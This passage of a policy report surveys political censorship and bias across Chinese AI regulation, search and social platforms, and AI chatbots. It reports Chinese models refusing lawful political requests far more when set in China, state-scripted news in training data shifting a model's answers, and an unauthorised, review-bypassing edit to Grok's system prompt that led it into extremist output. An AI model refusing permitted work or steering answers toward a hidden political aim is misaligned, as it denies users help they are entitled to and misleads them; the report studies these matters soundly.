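A model tested on 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The second group has to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company has to teach its model acceptable answers and can't pass by making it refuse everything about China.

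The new version keeps the pass marks from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). People now check 4,000 items of each type of training data, rather than 4,000 from the training data as a whole. The sampling and refusal tests moved from the main requirements to an appendix of reference methods, but the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers stayed in the main text. The new version also adds checks for hidden backdoors and rules for models that run on a user's own device.

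The 2025 text also drops an explicit ban on training with information that China blocks online, and a rule that companies building on someone else's model must choose one registered with the regulator. Companies may still be barred from doing these things, since they must filter out illegal content and other rules may apply. Users previously faced suspension after three banned inputs in a row or five in a day, but each company now sets its own limit.

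CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) doubts that companies racing to release models will follow the standard closely. But the regulator does sometimes enforce its rules. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources.

### How Chinese models answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others, released by early 2025, 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the questions in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other models refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models that Pan and Xu checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize,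 as a Japanese scientist.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 measures. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but it is only one model.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models more strictly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China and 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. Kimi, for example, offered a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed a user in China to official channels.

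The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government and 42% of requests that criticised one without organising anyone. This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The models seem less tolerant of criticism than those censors were. Companies may make their models refuse more than necessary because a forbidden answer is riskier for them than an unnecessary refusal. The standard's 5% limit should discourage unnecessary refusals, but companies can write the test questions themselves.

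Chinese regulation can't be the whole explanation, because American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of their answers, compared with 2% when asked in English. A count of refusals alone would miss these answers.

### What remains after a download

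A refusal can come from a filter that the company runs around its service or from the model's weights. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics on DeepSeek's developer interface and found that a filter blocked some of them, returning only the error message "Content Exists Risk." People who download the weights and run the model independently avoid that filter, but the model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining and post-training.

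Research cited in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) traced censorship in DeepSeek-R1 to both the model's weights and the online service. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found political refusals in a downloadable model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and showed that someone with the weights can change how the model refuses. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's filter as refusals, so the 86.1% figure doesn't separate them from refusals by the model itself.

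A foreign company that builds a product on such weights may pass the restrictions on to its customers without knowing it. The restrictions can affect even questions that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong. Further training can remove such behaviour, but the company first has to find it by testing ordinary questions as well as political ones, in both Chinese and English.

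The Chinese state also influences models that it doesn't regulate. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages from news that the state had scripted or selected. They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most were probably copies on other sites.

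The researchers then gave an older open model, Llama 2, extra pretraining on scripted articles. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. Commercial models' answers about China's institutions were also more favourable in Chinese than in English. This is better evidence of influence through training than anyone has produced for Russia's Pravda network, although Waight and colleagues think China's influence has so far been unintentional.

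### How democratic rules compare

China's rules name forbidden viewpoints, such as those that harm the national image. Russia's aggregator law named none and looked like a rule about accuracy, but its exemption depended on a state-controlled register. Checking a law for banned opinions is therefore not enough. The European rules on self-preferencing and delisting don't favour any political view, and no state register decides which publishers they cover. Democracies sometimes restrict viewpoints, as Germany does with Holocaust denial, and American procurement rules address viewpoints in the output of AI models that the government buys.

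The right to appeal differs more clearly. Google appealed the Shopping decision in two European courts, and a person whose delisting request fails can go to a regulator. China's standard requires AI companies to accept complaints and set deadlines for handling them, but it gives a website no way to challenge its exclusion from training data. Yandex did not admit to having a list, so *Novaya Gazeta* could hardly appeal against it. European newspapers also can't appeal when Google delists their articles.

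Democracies do less well at letting outsiders see what a company has removed. Google publishes totals of government removal requests but keeps individual delistings confidential. In 2022 Yandex at least told people who searched for *Novaya Gazeta Europe*, a successor to *Novaya Gazeta* founded abroad, that Russian law had required it to remove some links (Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022)). AI models make removals harder to detect. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, but normally only the user sees a model's refusal, and nobody can tell from an answer that the company left a newspaper out of the training data.

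## Charges of political bias against search and social platforms

Since 2016, both conservatives and liberals in the United States have accused platforms of favouring the other side, even though the government keeps no list of approved news outlets like the one Yandex uses to choose its headlines.

### From Trending Topics to the end of fact-checking

In May 2016 Gizmodo reported a former Facebook contractor's claim that colleagues had kept conservative stories out of Trending Topics, a box of popular news that many users assumed software had chosen. Facebook investigated and told the Senate that its staff had approved conservative and liberal topics at almost the same rate, though it could not rule out bias by individuals. Facebook stopped using a list of outside news sites to judge a story's importance, and in August it dismissed the editors and relied more on software. Within days the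 box promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook closed Trending Topics in 2018.

That August, Donald Trump accused Google of rigging its news results against him. According to The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, the conservative blog PJ Media had claimed that liberal sites supplied 96% of Google's news results for "Trump". Techdirt's *Actual Research On Political Bias In Search Results Would Be Useful* (2018) cited a check of the same sites, which found that those labelled left-wing published more and had more links from other sites. Google denied any political aim and announced no change to its rankings. In December its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a House committee that individual employees could not manipulate the results, as Carbone (2019) reported in *Google rewards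 reputable reporting over left-wing politics, Economist study finds*. His statement did not address whether rules adopted by the whole company might be biased.

In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop said to have belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter blocked links to the story under its rule against hacked material, and Facebook showed it to fewer people while waiting for fact-checkers. Fortune's *The perils of letting social media titans correct misinformation* (2020) compared the platforms to a referee deciding on a penalty kick in overtime. Republicans accused Twitter and Facebook of protecting Biden.

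Twitter had no proof of a hack, and newspapers later authenticated some of the emails. Within two days Twitter narrowed its rule, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called the blocking wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company, Meta, wrote in 2024 that Facebook should not have demoted the story. At Senate hearings in autumn 2020, Republicans complained that platforms removed too much and Democrats that they removed too little. Twitter and Facebook suspended Trump after the Capitol riot in January 2021. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of its decisions, upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date.

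After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he gave selected journalists access to internal messages, which they published as the Twitter Files. The messages showed staff arguing over whether the hacking rule covered the laptop story, and removal requests from both the Trump White House and the Biden campaign. Musk and his supporters said they proved that the government had directed censorship, but Matt Taibbi, who published the first set, wrote that he had seen no evidence of government involvement in the laptop decision. Later sets showed that Twitter had secretly limited the reach of some accounts, including that of a Stanford professor who opposed Covid lockdowns. Twitter had earlier denied "shadow banning", which it defined narrowly. By the time the files appeared, Musk had let Trump back and dropped the rule against Covid misinformation.

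In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased, but he offered no data to support this. Meta replaced them with a version of X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections and rate each other's. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the year before, and he answered "Probably" when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to his threats.

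### Can a biased ranking change votes?

The charge against Google matters more if rankings can affect elections. *America's Digital Shield* (Epstein, 2023), testimony to a Senate committee, reprints a 2015 paper in which Epstein and Ronald Robertson described what they call the search engine manipulation effect. Participants read short biographies of the candidates and chose a candidate. They then spent up to 15 minutes on an imitation search engine and chose again. Everyone could open the same web pages, but the researchers changed the order so that pages favouring one candidate came first.

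| Experiment | Participants | Election | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in San Diego | 102 each | Australia, 2010 | 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% |
| Online, United States | 2,100 | Australia, 2010 | 37.1% |
| India | 2,150 | India, 2014, during the voting | 10.6% |

In the third San Diego experiment, the researchers hid the bias by moving one page favouring the other candidate into third place in the search results. No participant showed any awareness of the bias.

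The percentages are easy to misread. In India, 728 people chose the candidate favoured by their group's search rankings before searching, and 805 did so afterwards. The increase of 77 is 10.6% of 728, but 3.6% of all participants. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig calculates that the ranking shifted between 2% and 4% of Indian participants, depending on the candidate. She considers this important but far below the figures that Epstein quotes in public.

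Epstein and Robertson estimated the largest winning margin that a search company could overturn by multiplying the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and the percentage rise in the favoured candidate's votes. With 80%, 10% and 25%, the margin is 2%. Among 1,000 voters, for example, 80 would be online and undecided. If they were split evenly between two candidates, a 25% rise would take the favoured candidate from 40 votes to 50 and leave the rival with 30, a lead equal to 2% of all voters. Zweig rejects the formula because the paper treats the 25% as the share of undecided voters who can be swayed. She is right that this description is wrong, since only ten of the 80, or 12.5%, switched. But the formula still gives the correct margin here, because each switch changes the lead by two votes.

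Epstein's summaries are harder to defend. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, one of his later studies, states that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". In the original paper, the figure for India reached about 20% only after the researchers removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The 80% figure came from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. Zweig objects that anyone who checks enough small groups will find a large number by chance.

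There is good evidence that biased search results have some effect on people who know little about a subject. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) found a 39% rise in a replication, part of a set of experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found rises of 18% to 31% on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of homosexuality among people without strong views. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might fade quickly, and real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and campaigns. The Indian participants, who knew the candidates well, changed their minds least.

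None of these experiments tested whether Google's rankings were biased. To find out, Epstein collected election searches from 95 people in 2016, 21 of them undecided, and paid online workers to rate the results for bias. He estimated that a pro-Clinton bias might have shifted between 2.6 million and 10.4 million votes. Trump raised the upper figure to 16 million and wrote that Google had "manipulated" the votes. In *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results* (Kruzel, 2019), Epstein denied ever saying that Google did so deliberately. The researchers had also discarded results from Gmail users, which looked less biased, because they suspected Google had identified those users and sent them neutral results. The estimate deserves little weight without an explanation of how 95 people's searches became millions of votes.

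### Did Google's results lean left?

The Economist ran a larger test. For each day of 2018, it searched Google for 31 terms from a browser with no history, in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links to news stories. It then predicted each outlet's share of the links from how much the outlet published on the subject, its popularity on social media, and measures of its accuracy and public trust. If Google favoured liberals, left-wing outlets should have received more links than predicted. Fox News reported that the *New York Times* got 7.7% of the links, against a predicted 9.2%, while Fox News itself got 3.2%, against a predicted 2.6%.

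The Economist found no overall ideological trend, though the *New York Times* got more links than expected for "Trump", as PJ Media had charged, and Fox News got far more than expected for "crime". The Economist warned that its study did not prove Google impartial, because its predictions relied on fact-checkers and prize juries that might themselves be biased. Google nevertheless told Press Gazette, when the *Daily Mail* accused it of bias, that The Economist and Stanford University had demonstrated there was none. The Stanford study, *Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019), found no bias toward either party's candidates in more than four million search results collected in the six months before the 2018 midterm elections.

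*Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) examined whether Google shows Democrats and Republicans different results. The researchers recruited 187 people to install a browser extension that recorded their results, and scored each website by how often registered Republicans and Democrats shared links to it on Twitter. They found little sign that Google tailored results to a person's politics. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so the ordering slightly favoured the right.

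Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, compared the news Google showed people with the news they chose to visit. On a partisanship scale from −1 to 1, the news that Google showed strong Republicans and strong Democrats in 2020 differed by 0.037. The gap was 0.096 for the results they clicked and 0.134 for all the news they visited online. Users' own choices separated them more than Google did. But this comparison could not detect a bias that affected everyone's results equally.

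Conservatives can point to a newer audit, *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, 2025), which found that both Google and Bing tended to prioritise left-leaning outlets before the 2024 election. This need not contradict The Economist, which also found that centre-left outlets got the most links, but only about as many as their reach and accuracy predicted. An article in The Conversation makes a similar point about Google News, which favours outlets with original reporting, large staffs and frequent articles. None of these criteria is explicitly political, but together they disadvantage partisan right-wing commentary. Whether that is bias depends on whether one thinks a news ranking should reward those things.

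### Who gained from Twitter's ranked feed

Liberals complained that social media algorithms promoted the right, and Twitter's own researchers found some support for this. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it left a random 1% of users with a feed in date order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared how many people in this group and in a sample of users with the ranked feed saw posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% means the ranked feed doubled a party's reach.

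Every major party gained reach from ranking, but in six of the seven countries the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. In Germany, the seventh, there was no significant difference. In Canada the Conservatives' reach rose by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%. In Britain the Conservatives' rose by 176% and Labour's by 112%. But far-right and far-left parties generally gained less than moderate ones. Among American news sources, right-leaning ones gained slightly more than left-leaning ones.

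When the researchers looked at politicians one by one, party made no significant difference. Both findings can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians in the same party each reach 100 different people in a date-ordered feed and 200 people in a ranked one. Each politician's audience doubles, but the party's total reach stays at 200 if the ranked feed shows both politicians to the same people, and rises to 400 if it shows them to different people.

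The researchers could not explain why the right gained more. They also warned that their figures did not measure the algorithm's effect exactly, because people with the date-ordered feed still saw posts that others had found through ranking. The study predates Musk's changes to the platform. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used test accounts on X before the 2024 election and found that the default feed for new accounts leaned right. When an account followed a few partisan figures, on either side, its feed soon showed mostly people on that side.

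### How one rule can suspend four times as many people on one side

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 users in group A and 1,000 in group B. It keeps a list of unreliable news sites and aims to suspend users who repeatedly link to them, though it misses one in ten of those users. The table gives three ways it could suspend 180 users from A and 45 from B.

| What happens | Repeat sharers of unreliable news (A, B) | Sharers the list identifies (A, B) | Suspended (A, B) |
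|---|---|---|---|
| The groups behave differently | 200, 50 | 200, 50 | 180, 45 |
| Staff excuse half of the B users they would normally suspend | 200, 100 | 200, 100 | 180, 45 |
| The list omits sites popular with B | 200, 100 | 200, 50 | 180, 45 |

In every case, members of group A can truthfully complain that the platform suspended them four times as often. When the groups simply behave differently, the company can truthfully answer that it treated everyone alike. It can give the same answer when the list is lopsided, because staff applied one list to everybody. Suspension totals can't settle the argument, so an investigator has to compare people who did the same thing, using a standard of reliability that both groups accept.

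In *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (*Nature*, 2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted election hashtags in October 2020, half for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites.

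To guard against a lopsided list, the researchers had politically balanced groups of ordinary people, as well as professional fact-checkers, rate 60 news sites. The difference in sharing remained even when only Republicans' ratings counted, according to MIT Sloan. These ratings are a good answer to Reason's objection that people disagree about what misinformation is. But the study does not show why Twitter suspended each account, so it can't rule out lenient treatment of Biden's supporters. Mosleh and colleagues claim only that unequal suspensions are not proof of bias. They also note that people who post election hashtags do not represent Americans in general.

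Republicans' posts are still flagged more often when users replace fact-checkers. X publishes a Community Note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 proposed notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic posts received an approved note, although Democrats appeared to post more on X. Zuckerberg may have had other reasons to prefer Community Notes, but these results weaken the claim that fact-checkers' politics caused the imbalance.

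The conservatives' best reply is that equal enforcement doesn't rule out bias if the companies' staff choose what to enforce. Even when rules are worded neutrally, a company still has to decide whether to act against unreliable links, hacked documents or insults. The laptop story is their strongest example, because Twitter applied a general rule to a newspaper report without evidence that the report had broken it. But one serious mistake doesn't establish a pattern, and the audits of Google found much less bias than Trump alleged.

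Liberals argue that ranking rewards the right even while moderation penalises it more often, as several researchers told the Federal Trade Commission when it opened an inquiry into platform censorship in 2025 (Tech Policy Press). Conservatives can answer with the argument Mosleh makes about suspensions. A feed that promotes whatever people are likely to read and share applies the same rule to everyone, but it will benefit right-wing politicians more if more people want to read their posts. Liberals who accept unequal suspensions as the result of different behaviour would need another reason to call unequal amplification biased. One possible reason is that a feed that rewards outrage harms everyone, but that is an objection to the rule, not to partisan favouritism.

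### Moody v. NetChoice: moderation as editorial judgment

In 2021 Florida passed a law barring large platforms from banning candidates for office, and Texas passed one barring them from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Both laws also required platforms to explain individual removals. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued. One federal appeals court found that Florida's law probably violated the First Amendment, while another upheld the Texas law, reasoning that moderation was not speech, according to Midpage's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*.

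On 1 July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion held that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it decides which posts to include in a feed and in what order. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, notes that the Court relied partly on a 1974 case in which it refused to make a newspaper print a candidate's reply. Kagan added that Texas could not interfere with those choices to create what it considered a better balance of opinions. The reasoning resembles that of the Search King ruling, which protected Google's PageRank scores. It also means a platform could openly favour one party without violating the First Amendment, which restricts governments, not private companies.

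The Court did not decide whether either law was valid. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, so it had to show that a substantial number of their applications were unconstitutional, and the lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds. Hogan Lovells points out that the answer might differ for direct messages. Kagan also left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply none of the company's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a company makes a protected choice when it lets an AI model decide which posts are hateful. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed much of the majority's reasoning as "nonbinding dicta", remarks that lower courts need not follow (Hudson 2024, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*). The law professor Eric Goldman (2024) expected a final answer to take years.

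### Murthy v. Missouri: who can sue over jawboning

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued the Biden administration, arguing that officials had engaged in censorship by urging companies to act against posts about Covid and the 2020 election. Lower courts ordered officials to stop. On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They had shown no "concrete link" between the officials' conduct and the restrictions on their own posts, as Howe wrote in *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*.

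Suppose Facebook removed a doctor's post about vaccines in March 2021 and the White House complained about such posts in April. The complaint can't have caused the removal. Even if it had come first, Facebook might have removed the post anyway under the Covid rules it already had. The plaintiffs also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that officials were likely to cause new restrictions on their posts. That was difficult in 2024, when officials were no longer pressing companies about Covid as they had in 2021.

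A month earlier, the Court had unanimously confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone's speech. National Review's *Supreme Court Turns a Blind Eye to Federal Authorities Pressuring Social-Media Companies* (2024) argued that *Murthy* makes this right hard to enforce because officials often apply pressure in private. The criticism is fair, since users can rarely obtain the messages they would need as evidence. On the other side, Free Press, a media advocacy group, argued that officials should be able to give platforms facts about foreign interference or threats of violence. The Court did not say when such contact becomes coercion, or whether the Biden administration had coerced platforms.

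Anyone who wanted to sue over Meta's decision to end fact-checking would face the same difficulty. A plaintiff would have to prove that Meta would not have made the change without Trump's threats against Zuckerberg. Trump said the threats had probably worked, but Zuckerberg gave other reasons for the change.

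## Charges of political bias against AI models

Nobody could prove why Meta dropped its fact-checkers. It is sometimes easier to find out why a chatbot's answers changed, because the cause may be a single sentence in the system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model.

### Who changed Gemini and Grok

In February 2024 Google's Gemini generated pictures of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers with the wrong race or sex. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. The tuning was meant to counter the stereotypes that image generators tend to copy from their training data. But it was a general rule, and it changed results that nobody meant to change, as may also have happened when Google's adult filter hid Dan Savage's page. Conservatives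 blamed the politics of Google's staff, who had indeed chosen the rule, even if they hadn't intended its absurd results.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has had more such incidents. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and said Musk had not been involved, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

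On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI said somebody had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning to dictate a response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that this person bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name anyone. In *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Gizmodo suspected Musk, who had been promoting the same claim, but admitted it had no proof. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok around the clock.

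Outsiders could see from the published prompts that, over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a code update that was separate from the underlying model and had been active for 16 hours (KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025)). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that old code in the update had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users.

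Musk gave different explanations. He first said Grok had been too eager to please its users. Maginative reported that a few days later he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix it through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. He and xAI could both be partly right, since the same instruction can have different effects on models trained on different text. But outsiders could read only the prompt, and had to rely on xAI's account of the rest.

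*The New York Times* tested the effect of xAI's prompts by asking Grok 41 political questions under prompts that the company had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version for businesses without xAI's added instructions gave much more neutral answers (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). xAI could therefore change Grok's politics within days, but it could not control the change precisely.

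The accusations continued in 2026, when Vice President JD Vance charged that the people building AI would push their politics into every answer. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objected that Vance seemed to exempt Musk, the one person already caught doing it.

### Missouri's question about five presidents

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about one prompt that asked chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. In a press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, his office complained that ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last. Bailey argued that companies that advertise their chatbots as neutral might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded records on how the companies select or censor inputs,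 and hinted that they could lose the legal protection that platforms have for other people's content.

The question has no purely factual answer. Bailey pointed out that Trump had moved the American embassy to Jerusalem, but someone has to decide how to weigh that against everything else a president did or said. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier argued that Bailey could not threaten an investigation to change how companies' products rank the president. *NRA v. Vullo* forbids that kind of coercion, and Missouri itself had complained of similar pressure in *Murthy*.

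Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School thought Bailey's legal theory was ridiculous but warned that its weakness might not matter. Companies may prefer appeasing an official to fighting, and a demand for documents can turn up embarrassing emails even if it would fail in court. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply. Bailey's inquiry does not appear to have led to a lawsuit.

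### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Trump cited the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, and singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as a destructive ideology.

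The second principle exempts judgments that users can find out about, which makes it partly a disclosure rule. A vendor can comply by publishing its system prompt, specifications or test results. An instruction to favour one party would break the rule if it were secret, but might not if it were published. The rule also does not clearly cover an unintended political lean that a model picked up in pretraining.

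The White House budget office, OMB, explained how to apply the order in December 2025. Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, every vendor must supply:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often describes training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

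An agency can also ask how training affected accuracy, what the system prompt and filters do, and whether the vendor changed the model to satisfy a foreign government. It can request the results of bias tests, such as those that use pairs of politically opposed prompts. Vendors should not normally have to hand over the weights. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

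China's standard requires a model to pass 90% of a test on its answers, but OMB's guidance sets no pass mark, so each agency must decide how much bias is too much. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. No agency appears to have ended a contract over a breach of the two principles, so their main effect so far has probably been to add paperwork.

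Trump defended the order as a buyer's decision. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This is a reasonable position for any customer, and nobody else has to use the version an agency buys.

The free-speech objection is that the order condemns one side's ideas by name. Its definition of DEI includes "incorporation of concepts like" systemic racism and unconscious bias. A company that wants to keep its contracts might make its model avoid those subjects, as Yandex dropped every unregistered news site. OMB's guidance is more even-handed than the order because its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the reference to DEI. But the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall points out in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration has not explained how to define or measure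 bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship.

In 2013 the US Supreme Court held that the government may set terms for a programme it funds, but may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside that programme. By rough analogy, an agency could demand a particular system prompt for the model it buys, because that prompt need not affect other customers. A demand to change the model's training would be harder to justify, because companies usually sell the same trained model to everybody.

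### Why officials have more leverage than they had over search

AI companies sell directly to the US government, which was never an important customer for search rankings. Platformer noted that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won a defence contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In the fights over search, a senator who disliked Google's results could hold a hearing, and an antitrust case took years.

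Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, and his department labelled the company a supply chain risk (internetcases, *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*). That label could do more damage than a cancelled contract because it could also drive away other companies that work for the military.

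On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked all three measures. She wrote that the department could simply have stopped using Claude, and that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" for criticising the government in public. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the decision "a disgrace" and alleged dozens of factual errors. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude rather than its political answers, but officials could use the same methods against a company whose answers they disliked.

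In June 2026 the government used two more kinds of leverage. An executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

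If a model's successor arrives as quickly as Claude Fable 5's did, a nineteen-day delay takes up more than a fifth of the time in which the model is the company's newest product. Google could keep its search engine running while it fought the European Commission for years. But an AI company that wants to release a model next week has much less time to argue, which gives it a reason to agree to changes that no court would order.

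There is no public evidence that officials have used export controls or pre-release access to change a model's political answers. Such changes would be hard to detect, because users can't compare a model with a version the company never released, and by November the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework.

### Four ways to measure political slant

Companies and academics have meanwhile tried to establish whether the models are biased at all. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally liberal to emotionally conservative. Another model then graded the answers for five faults:

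- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without a good reason

On a bias scale from 0 (none) to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotional liberal prompts biased the models more than conservative ones did.

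OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. That percentage is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about subjects other than politics. In a million answers, 0.01% is 100, so if only 1,000 of the million concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could be biased. OpenAI left out answers that relied on web search, so the test doesn't cover bias in the choice of sources.

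For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts that made similar requests from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models acknowledged the other side's arguments much less reliably. Opus 4.1 did so most often, in 46% of its answers.

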